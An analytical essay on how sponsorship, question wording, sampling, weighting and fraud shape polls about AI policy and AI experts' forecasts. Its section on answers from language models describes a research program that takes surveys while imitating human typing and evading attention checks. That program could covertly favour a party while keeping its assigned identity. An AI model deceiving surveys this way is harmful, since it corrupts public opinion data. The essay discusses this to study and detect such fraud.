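Changing the policy affected the answers more than changing the introduction did. In Public First's March survey, 24 percent thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48 percent thought it was a bad one. In July, 49 percent of voters supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25 percent opposed it. Four months of news and a different sample may explain some of the difference, but people also had good reason to answer differently, because a pause is temporary and this one covered only advanced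 research.

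## How sponsors shape published results

Most polls in AI policy debates come from people with a stake in the results. AIPI, which is unusually frank about its stake, says the field lacks an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it will fill that role. It also wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to use polling to establish itself as an expert on AI safety. A group with these aims may not cheat, but it has preferences about how each poll turns out and makes many choices that outsiders never see.

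### Choosing what to ask about

A sponsor can tilt the evidence without writing an unfair question, by choosing what to ask and where. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026), for example, surveyed the constituents of Lori Trahan, who was working on a preemption bill. There is no particular reason to study AI opinion in that district except that Trahan needs its votes. The results could be accurate even if the poll was run mainly to put pressure on her.

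Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paid for the July 2026 poll that found 75 percent support for AI rules in Massachusetts. According to GBH, the company has long favoured stronger government oversight than many of its competitors have. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026) contains the questions and toplines from the poll of 1,264 registered voters. Respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI described their biggest worry in their own words. The most common answer was job loss and economic effects, at 32 percent, while 15 percent named misuse and abuse of power, a category that included AI taking over.

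The poll's question about risk listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and large-scale cyberattacks, and none of its questions covered what the state should do about lost jobs. That is reasonable for a poll about a bill on catastrophic risk, but it makes the poll a poor guide to what Massachusetts voters most want from AI law. John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern University, told GBH that the numbers probably understate public concern because they focus on "big one-shot risks".

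The 75 percent figure came from a question that described rules requiring the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties for noncompliance. The question listed the harms the rules were meant to prevent but mentioned no costs or opposing arguments, and it left out the commission that GBH says the legislation would create. Voters had just answered three questions about oversight and danger, including one about how likely serious harm would be without regulation.

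Only 13 percent had heard a great deal or a fair amount about the lawmakers' efforts, so most respondents were judging the description they had just been given. A fuller description would probably have lowered the 75 percent somewhat, but I doubt it would have reversed the 75 to 13 lead, since SB 1047 still had clear majority support in California when AIPI and Dean Ball included the case against it.

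### Testing several wordings and keeping the best

A sponsor can test several wordings of a poll question and publish only the most favorable result, much as campaigns often test several versions of a message before choosing one. Suppose there are many equally fair ways to ask about a bill. Across all of them, support averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, so about two-thirds of the wordings give results between 42 and 58 percent. If a sponsor tests five of them on separate samples and publishes the one with the most support, the published figure will average about 59 percent, even though each question was fair.

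The calculation uses an order statistic, here the largest of five random draws. Let F(z) be the probability that one wording scores no more than z standard deviations above the average. The best of the five scores no more than z only if all five do, which has probability F(z)^5 if the results are independent. If individual results also follow a bell curve, the best of five averages 1.163 standard deviations above the middle. With a standard deviation of 8 points, that is 9.3 points above the 50 percent average, or 59.3 percent.

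If a sponsor tests five wordings and each independently has a one-in-two chance of falling below 50 percent, all five will do so only one time in 32. The sponsor therefore has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one majority to publish.

| Wordings tested | Expected best result, standard deviation of 8 points | Expected best result, standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
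| 2 | 54.5% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 53.1% |
| 20 | 64.9% | 53.7% |

Most of the gain from testing several wordings comes from the first few. An opponent who tests five wordings and publishes the result with the lowest support can expect a figure of about 41 percent, so the two sides could publish results almost 19 points apart even when the public is evenly split.

The most doubtful assumption is that the results are independent, because one person's five drafts will tend to resemble each other. If any two results have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain falls from 9.3 to 6.6 points. Sampling error matters less. If the sponsor tests each wording on only 200 people and then reruns the winner on a large sample, the part of its lead that came from luck disappears, but the second poll should still find about 58.5 percent because most of the lead came from the wording.

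The size of the advantage depends mainly on how much results vary between wordings. The 8-point figure is an assumption, and it is far too high for some questions. The results for YouGov's three versions of the question about a six-month pause had a standard deviation of only about 2 points, so a sponsor choosing among wordings like those would gain very little. Results can vary much more when the wordings change the alternatives on offer or which parts of a bill people hear about.

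No AI pollster discussed here has published a record of the wordings it tried and dropped, so nobody can say how common this practice is. The same arithmetic applies when a sponsor asks five fair questions in one survey and releases only the most favorable result.

### Leaving results out and picking a headline

MassINC Polling Group published both the full results of the Anthropic poll and a one-page summary, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models to mitigate risks* (2026). The summary gives the 75 percent and lists nine safety requirements, each with at least 77 percent support. It omits the least popular proposal in the survey, a state fund for AI companies and research, which voters supported by 50 to 31. It also omits how few people had heard about the lawmakers' plans.

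The page reports that 70 percent wanted Massachusetts to lead on safety rules instead of waiting for other states. It omits the survey's question about waiting for the federal government, on which 66 percent wanted the state to lead. The two majorities are similar in size, but the omitted figure was more relevant because by July 2026 the dispute was between the states and Congress.

AIPI made a bigger choice with its joint poll on SB 1047 when it based the headline on the first question, on which supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to one. On a later question, asked after further arguments and lists of names, the ratio was about 1.5 to one. The first question was a sensible choice because it asked directly about the bill, and AIPI published both results. A sponsor opposed to the bill would surely have based its headline on the later question.

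Some sponsors release results that don't help them. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, posted the topline of a December 2025 Morning Consult survey in which 60 percent of registered voters agreed that AI would enable scientific breakthroughs. Anthropic reported from its own research that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result is unflattering to the industry, but it also suits a company that favours more oversight, which weakens it as evidence of candour.

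Errors in later reporting of a poll don't always favour its sponsor. GBH reported that support for the nine requirements in the Massachusetts poll averaged 56 percent, but the nine figures in the topline average about 86 percent.

### Blue Rose Research and its critic

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, combined results from four online surveys in a slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. The firm says voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors have included large technology companies, attacked the deck in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling it "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". The published questions support some of ITIF's charges but not others.

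The charge of partisanship is largely right. The deck ends with a comparison of more than 1,000 social media and influencer-style videos, tested between January 2025 and March 2026, and concludes that populist messages about AI "increase" support for Democrats more than other topics do. ITIF says this reveals the poll's "ultimate purpose", which goes further than the deck does. The video experiments were separate from the opinion questions, but readers should know that the firm was looking for messages that help one party.

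ITIF also makes a good case that some questions were lopsided. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked what the government should prioritize in managing AI. One answer was to help workers who lose their jobs, even if that limited technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Lower profits for somebody else are a much smaller drawback than lost jobs. Helping workers was chosen by 58 percent of respondents, and the incentives by 20 percent.

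ITIF shortened both answers when it quoted them, using ellipses to cut the reason for the incentives, "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world". Respondents did see that reason, which is probably the industry's most popular argument. Among Trump voters, who might be expected to like it most, the answer about workers still led by 50 to 24.

Blue Rose asked a worse question two slides after the one ITIF criticized. It asked how people would prefer to fund a programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and offered a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, a tax on fortunes above $50 million, or "not sure". Respondents could not choose to fund the programme from existing taxes or reject it. The 49 percent who chose the tax on AI companies may include many people who would rather have neither tax.

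ITIF's accusation of priming is weak. It says Blue Rose's poll introduced the idea of an economy "already rigged for the elite" and then treated the 64 percent who agreed as confirmation. The quoted phrase comes from the summary in the poll's slide deck, which was written for readers. In December 2025, Blue Rose asked respondents whether things in America are rigged for the elite or mostly fair for everyone, and 26 percent chose "mostly fair". It asked its AI questions in separate surveys between January and March, so the December question could not have primed those answers within the same interview. The deck doesn't give the order of questions within each survey, so other questions may have primed respondents.

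ITIF's claim that the deck conflates AI with the cost of living is better supported. None of the published questions asks whether people connect the two, and AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. Oddly, more people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI (56 percent) than were concerned about such a loss for any reason (52 percent). Anyone worried about the first should also be worried about the second. Mentioning AI seems to have raised concern by about 4 points, even though losing a job because of AI is less likely than losing one for any reason.

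ITIF says Blue Rose's deck "buries" an even split on AI's future development, with 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, and leads with the 69 percent who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. But both results are on the same slide, under a title that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the summary. ITIF doesn't mention another result on that slide, that 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. ITIF picked the result most favourable to AI and called it "actual public sentiment", which is much the same selective presentation it accuses Blue Rose of.

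The deck's summary deserves more criticism than ITIF gave it. It says 57 percent of Americans feel "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up". The only matching result in the deck is the 57 percent who said AI is advancing too fast, and people can think that without having trouble keeping up. The summary also says 79 percent worry that the government has no plan for "the displacement of entire industries in a tinderbox economy". No published question includes the word "tinderbox", and the 79 percent were concerned about the lack of a plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. The disappearance of whole industries was a separate item, at 77 percent.

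Finally, ITIF objects to a sample advertisement in the deck that says AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. Blue Rose gives no source for that projection. The objection is a fair criticism of the advertisement, but it does not undermine the polling results, since nothing suggests that people saw the advertisement before answering those questions.

### Whether respondents care who is asking

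Sponsors could also affect answers directly if respondents know who is paying and want to please or annoy them. Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues tested this in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* with 3,000 members of two American online panels. In early 2007, they answered a University of Michigan survey that included questions on gun control. A month later, the panel members were invited to what looked like an unrelated survey. The researchers randomly named one of three invented sponsors: the National Coalition of Gun Owners, the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence or the neutral-sounding National Center for the Study of Crime.

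The sponsor's name made almost no difference to who took part. Completion rates were 66 percent for the gun owners' survey and 68 percent for each of the others, and people who liked a sponsor were not noticeably more likely to respond to its survey.

The sponsor had some effect on answers. When the gun owners were the sponsor, people became less favourable to gun control than they had been a month earlier, relative to those surveyed under the other two sponsors. The two advocacy groups also seemed to strengthen people's existing views, although that pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, it would partly cancel out in the overall result, because supporters and opponents would be moving in opposite directions.

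Tourangeau and colleagues think respondents use the sponsor's name to work out what a question means and what sort of answer would be useful. They describe an earlier experiment in which some people answered a "Sexual Harassment Survey" from a feminist organisation and others answered the same questions in a "Work Atmosphere Study" from a neutral institute. The first group judged every situation more likely to be harassment. An AI poll in a safety group's name might similarly lead people to read "serious risks" as meaning catastrophes. But the experiment changed the survey's title along with its sponsor, so the organisation's name may not have been the main cause of the difference.

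Tourangeau, Presser and Sun (2014) found that partisan sponsorship made only minor differences, though they had expected dramatic ones. *The Impact of Partisan Sponsorship on Political Surveys* reports their three experiments on whether to name a partisan sponsor, one of which also varied which sponsor it was.

Respondents don't seem especially eager to please researchers. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether people guess what a study is meant to show and change their answers to support it. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and concluded that online survey experiments are fairly robust to this problem.

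However, *Who is asking?* uses interviews with more than 50,000 people in 36 African countries and finds that mistaken beliefs about who sponsored the survey had a "significant and substantive" effect on the political trust people reported. Those beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who suspected that the government sent the interviewer may already have differed in how much they trusted it. People also have more reason to be careful in a country where criticising the government is risky than in an anonymous online poll about AI audits.

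Naming the sponsor of an American AI poll probably has too small an effect to change which side has a clear majority, though it could matter in a close result. It is a poor explanation for differences as large as those between the SB 1047 polls. MassINC Polling Group's topline doesn't show whether voters knew that Anthropic was paying for the poll. That would be worth knowing, but I am more concerned about the missing arguments against the bill.

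### When the sponsor has an interest

A poll's result can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in it. Anthropic wanted evidence of support for AI rules, and Massachusetts voters may well support them by a wide margin. TechNet wanted evidence for a national policy, and most Americans seem to want the federal government to take the lead. An interested sponsor may also be the only one willing to pay for a poll on an obscure state bill.

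Defenders of sponsored polling add that readers can judge the questions for themselves if the sponsor publishes them. The dispute over Blue Rose supports this. The firm's slides alone show that its tax question left out obvious answers and that ITIF's quotation left out the case for the industry. Readers could not have seen either omission if Blue Rose had released only percentages.

But disclosure can miss the kind of selection described in the calculation. A sponsor who tested five wordings could publish the winning questionnaire in full, and a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it without seeing the other four versions. To make the selection visible, the sponsor would have to publish its planned questions before the poll began or release every version it tried.

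Election results provide a check on polls that doesn't depend on the sponsor's honesty. Forecasters such as FiveThirtyEight have compared polls released by campaigns and parties with election results, and found that these polls overstate support for the sponsor's side by several percentage points on average. Some of this bias presumably comes from selective release, since a campaign has little reason to publish a poll that shows it losing. Forecasters can correct for the bias by subtracting its usual size from new polls of this kind.

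Polls on AI audits or preemption can't be checked against an election result. Voters almost never decide these questions directly, and even a referendum would measure opinion on the official ballot wording after months of campaigning. If one poll finds 75 percent support for a bill and another finds 50, no later count will show which was closer. A reader can compare polls from sponsors with opposite interests, but only if the polls ask about the same policy with the same alternatives, and those from TechNet and its opponents didn't.

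## Who is sampled and what the margin of error leaves out

AIPI (2024) reported a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for its July poll of 1,000 people on SB 1047. A month later, Bold Decision (2024) reported a margin of 3.09 points for its own poll of 1,005 people. Since the samples were almost the same size, Bold Decision's margin is probably smaller because it leaves out more sources of error, not because the poll was more precise.

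### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses people at random from the population, and each person has a known chance of selection. All five surveys in Roser's comparison used probability samples. Quinnipiac dialled random landline and mobile numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels whose members had been recruited at random, mostly by post. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up to take surveys, often after seeing an advert and usually for a small reward. Roser left opt-in polls out because he thought they could be badly biased.

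Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because many of the people chosen never reply. *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that fewer Americans now answer calls from unknown numbers and that some pollsters settle for whoever is easiest to reach. If the people who don't reply think differently about AI from those who do, even a randomly selected sample will miss that difference.

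Opt-in panels may overstate how much the public likes AI. People who take online surveys for money probably spend more time online and use AI more than average, and AI users like it better than other people do. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 29 percent expected a negative one. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9 percent expected a positive impact and 54 percent a negative one.

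Suppose an opt-in panel had half as many non-users as the population (10 percent instead of 21) and more heavy users (50 percent instead of 34). If each group answered as it did in Annenberg's survey, positive views minus negative views would be -15 instead of -21. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI would fall only from 68 to 67 percent, because 63 percent of heavy users agree. A panel with too many heavy users might therefore distort answers about sentiment more than answers about regulation. The calculation assumes that survey volunteers think like other people who use AI as much as they do, which may not be true.

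### What weighting does

Pollsters try to correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If a sample has 700 graduates and 300 non-graduates but the population is 40 percent graduates, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.57 of a person and each non-graduate as 2 people, which matches the population's 40 to 60 split.

This weighting makes the estimate less precise. Sixty percent of the result now depends on 300 non-graduates, so a few unusual respondents among them can move it a lot. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate over that of a simple random sample. A common approximation multiplies the sample size by the sum of the squared weights and divides by the square of their sum. Here it gives 1.43, so these 1,000 interviews are about as informative as 700 from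 a simple random sample.

Weights can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. AIPI weighted its July sample by education, gender, race, "survey engagement" and the 2020 election result. Annenberg lists age, sex, race, education and region as its weighting traits. Neither list includes AI use, although weighting on other traits can help a little. About 37 percent of Annenberg's summer respondents were heavy AI users, and weighting lowered that to 34 percent.

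### Working out the margin

The usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share giving an answer. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. For Bold Decision's 1,005 interviews and a design effect of 1, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,005), or 3.09 points. That is exactly the margin it reported, so Bold Decision treated its online interviews as a simple random sample with no cost from weighting.

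The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and reported a design effect of 1.68. The design effect raised the survey's margin of error from 2.7 to 3.5 percentage points.

The same formula can be used to estimate a survey's design effect from its reported margin of error. AIPI's 1,000 interviews would have a margin of 3.1 points in a simple random sample. AIPI reported 5.2, which is 1.68 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 2.8. (The match between this ratio and Annenberg's design effect of 1.68 is a coincidence.) AIPI's poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 355 people.

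Lobbyists are not the only ones who report the smaller figure. David Binder Research reported it in its May poll for supporters of SB 1047, as did the University of Southern California (USC) in its September poll, which found majority support for the bill.

| Poll | Interviews | Reported margin | Design effect | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | 800 | ±3.5 | 1.0 | 800 |
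| AIPI, July 2024 | 1,000 | ±5.2 | 2.8 | 355 |
| AIPI, early August 2024 | 1,000 | ±4.9 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Bold Decision, August 2024 | 1,005 | ±3.09 | 1.0 | 1,005 |
| AIPI and Dean Ball, September 2024 | 1,018 | ±3.5 | 1.3 | 780 |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | 1,136 | ±3.1 | 1.1 | 1,000 |
| USC, September 2024 | 1,685 | ±2.4 | 1.0 | 1,685 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | 1,330 | ±3.5 | 1.68 | 790 |

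Only Annenberg published its design effect. The others are calculated from the reported margins of error, so a value of 1.0 shows what the pollster assumed, not how good the sample was.

A pollster that accounts for weighting in its margin of error can therefore look less precise than one that doesn't. If Bold Decision had used weights as uneven as AIPI's, its true margin would also have been about 5.2 points. AIPI's large design effect suggests that its July respondents were very unlike the Californians it wanted to represent, and so needed heavy weighting. By September the design effect had fallen to 1.3, though AIPI weighted on the same traits. AIPI may have found a better sample or changed its method.

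The margin of error on net support (support minus opposition) is larger than the headline margin, because each person who switches from support to opposition changes the gap by two people. It is about 8 points for AIPI's July result of +39 and about 5 for Bold Decision's -18, even if we accept that firm's design effect of 1. Together, these give a margin of roughly 10 points on the difference between the polls. The actual difference was 57 points, so chance in picking respondents explains very little of it.

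The margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so Bold Decision's would have been 3.09 points whether its question described small startups or the developers of giant models. The margin also doesn't account for people who never join panels or respondents who lie. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't apply to an opt-in panel, because nobody drew the members at random. Pollsters who report a margin for such a panel are assuming that weighting has made the volunteers behave like a random sample.

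### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

Pollsters also choose which population to measure. For its 2025 survey of California, the Carnegie Endowment interviewed 1,601 adults in English or Spanish, whether or not they could vote. Economic Security Project Action's poll covered registered voters. David Binder Research sampled a narrower group, selecting people by their voting history and then asking whether they were likely to vote in November.

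A legislator worried about re-election will care most about likely voters. A survey of all adults is better for learning what the people affected by a law think of it, since an AI hiring tool can also reject someone who isn't a citizen or never votes.

Whether a poll samples likely voters or all adults probably matters less for AI than it does in an election. Likely voters tend to be older than other adults, and in Annenberg's summer survey 47 percent of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Moving 8 percent of a sample from the youngest group to the oldest would lower the overall negative share by only 1.4 points, and the share who think the government has regulated too little by 0.3 points. Voters and non-voters differ in more than age, so the real gap could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to match the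 wording effects in the SB 1047 polls.

### False answers

In December 2023 an opt-in poll found that 20 percent of American adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that when Pew asked 5,140 members of its probability panel the same question in the same words, only 3 percent of the under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group. The opt-in poll also found 48 percent of young adults opposed to legal abortion, compared with 23 percent in Pew's survey.

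Pew blames "bogus respondents", who click through surveys quickly to earn the reward. They seem to answer yes often, perhaps because answering no can end the survey early, and many claim to be young or Hispanic. Among opt-in respondents in a 2022 test, 12 percent of those under 30 and 24 percent of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no Americans have.

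Bogus answers distort small percentages the most. If 17.5 percent of a group are bogus respondents who agree with everything, a true figure of 3 percent becomes 20. A true figure of 60 percent becomes 67, which is wrong but still a majority. Polls would therefore still show broad support for AI safety rules, but a startling minority, such as young people who want an AI for president, might consist entirely of bogus respondents.

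In *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, the political scientist John Sides (2024) says he thinks many readers drew the wrong lesson from Pew's result. He points out that opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. YouGov, which ran the Holocaust poll for The Economist, is also one of the better opt-in pollsters. Sides advises readers to be wary of single findings that depend on a small subgroup and a touchy subject.

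YouGov's experience in Britain supports that advice. Its survey for the Bible Society suggested a revival in churchgoing, especially among the young. NatCen's *No revival in sight* recounts that in 2026 YouGov said the research was flawed because some respondents had apparently given fraudulent answers. The Bible Society blamed YouGov. David Voas, a specialist in research on religion, said the Bible Society was also to blame, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). He said experts had been warning it about bogus respondents for most of a year, and called the findings "too good to be true". AI campaigners also commission opt-in polls, and would find it just as hard to doubt a welcome result.

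Some of this fraud is organised. EKOS (2026), a polling firm that promotes its own probability panel, cites a 2025 American indictment over an alleged $10 million scheme to sell made-up survey responses.

### Answers from language models

Bogus respondents are easy to catch when they make implausible claims, such as commanding a submarine, but a language model doesn't make such mistakes. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that takes surveys by itself. He gave it an invented age, income, education and party, and a memory of its earlier answers. It imitated a person's mouse movements and typing, including typos. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, it made 10 errors. When he gave it tasks that are easy for a model but hard for people, such as quoting the Constitution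 exactly, it nearly always declined to try.

Westwood also showed that one added instruction could make the program favour a political party while still reporting its assigned party membership. He calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls in the last week of the 2024 presidential race. Those polls were nearly tied, whereas fake opponents would have to fill about 280 of the 1,000 places to erase a lead like the 59 to 20 in AIPI's July poll. Seventy-two fake opponents would still cut net support by 10 points, though, and a pollster might not notice them.

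Researchers disagree about whether this happens much in practice. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that checks devices and compares behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, the survey platform, and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 percent of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders couldn't verify the study because Prolific had kept its detection tool private.

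The best evidence so far is more mixed. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports results from tests that looked for inhuman typing patterns or hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. The researchers first gave the tests to 211 people in person to see how often real humans fail, and 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate was 6 percent on Prolific, which isn't significantly higher, 12 percent on Cint, 20 percent on Qualtrics' panel and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. These samples had between 76 and 205 respondents each, so the figures are rough, and some respondents who failed may have been humans pasting text.

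The tests caught every agent that worked without human help, except one whose designer had studied the tests beforehand. That agent always got through, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The loss would deter someone cheating for the money, but not a lobby group, which could buy 72 responses for about $450. The group would still need 72 convincing panel accounts.

Respondents who fail the tests may especially distort results on questions about AI itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. Including those who failed made Mechanical Turk's respondents look far more tolerant of AI than the people interviewed in person, and removing them eliminated most of the difference.

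The low rate on Prolific is reassuring for the many AI experiments that recruit there, at least for multiple-choice questions. But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Checking the text alone may not identify AI-written answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. A pollster who asks people to explain in writing why AI worries them may therefore collect some answers written by AI.

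Random recruitment is a good defence against AI agents, because they can't join a panel that only admits people the pollster has selected. Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune. A panel member could still use a chatbot to answer the questionnaire.

### A pollster with no respondents

Some polls have no respondents. On October 20, 2026, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented nearly all of its data. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports that The New York Times and Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin had included its election polls in their averages. The firm called the fabrication an experiment in how little scrutiny polls receive. It claimed to have run one real poll, in Nebraska, paid for with donations.

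The polling firm Wedgewood had passed earlier checks. Before using its numbers, The New York Times asked who the pollsters were, how they drew and weighted their samples, and who paid them, and the firm answered. The polling site FiftyPlusOne made similar inquiries in June. In October, after asking about discrepancies in the numbers, the site exposed the firm. By then Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan Democrat, had dropped out of her race. She said her fundraising "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll put her in single digits.

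It was the year's second such case. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026) reports that a firm called Median Strategies confessed in August to faking polls, including one that the mayor of Los Angeles had already cited as proof of momentum. Another pollster had interviewed real people and then altered some of their answers. FiftyPlusOne quotes the pollster's admission that it moved some of one candidate's supporters to another because the first candidate was doing better than it expected.

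Nothing suggests that anyone invented the AI polls discussed here. But an invented poll on a state AI bill would be harder to catch than Wedgewood's were, because there may be no rival poll or election result to check it against. A printed margin of error doesn't show that a poll is real, since anyone can calculate one for an invented sample. A detailed account of methods doesn't show it either, since Wedgewood supplied one on request. A legislator's office would learn more by asking which company provided the respondents and then phoning that company.

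## Framing in surveys of AI experts

The research group AI Impacts has tested several times whether question wording affects AI researchers' answers. These researchers might seem less susceptible to wording than the public because they know what "AI" means and have usually thought about where it is heading. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before, offering them $50 each to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 replied, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. For many questions, AI Impacts used split ballots, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups.

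### Every task or every occupation

The survey defined human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

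The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be closer, because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, and machines that do every task better than people should be able to do nearly all occupations. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey. It first appeared in the 2016 survey, which 352 researchers answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes that survey.

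Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. The first row of the table shows the median for respondents asked for a number of years, and the other rows show medians for those asked for a probability.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
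| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The choice of noun may not explain the whole difference. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, people will probably give a later date for automating all of them. The question about tasks had no such lead-in, and only it told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

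Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. One possibility is the build-up, and they could measure its effect by leaving it out for a random half of respondents. Another is that "task" makes researchers think of short, well-defined problems like those in AI benchmarks, while "occupation" makes them think of a whole person with responsibilities.

Later writers have sometimes confused the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is much easier to meet. If AI Impacts had used it, a gap of several decades would be far less surprising.

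### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone arriving to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

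The 2047 figure is therefore a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057. Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90 percent implies that it eventually will. Respondents could write "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years, but the question doesn't encourage that answer.

The published date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. When opinion is divided, the average and the median can differ widely. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 90, 10 and 5 percent, the average is 35 percent but the median is 10 percent.

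Adamczewski combined the task and occupation questions, partly because people had cited the 2047 date far more often than the 2116 one. He also took medians, and the 50 percent point moved to 2073, but he had very little confidence that medians were better than averages here. He advised against reporting a single year, because it hides how widely the forecast spreads probability across years. He suggested saying instead that experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 and likely (80 percent) by 2103.

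### Three questions about extinction

Wording had less effect on researchers' estimates of how likely catastrophe is. AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians and means come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the last column comes from Grace and colleagues.

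| Cause or time limit in the question | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as it did for the public in Zhang and Dafoe's survey.

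The doubled median exaggerates the effect of the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10 percent, and the median jumps from 5 to 10 when the share giving at least 10 percent passes one half. Here that share rose by only 4 points. The difference in means, about 3 points, is a better guide to how much the wording mattered.

It is less clear what disaster the respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes that some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey of experts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked more concretely about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population.

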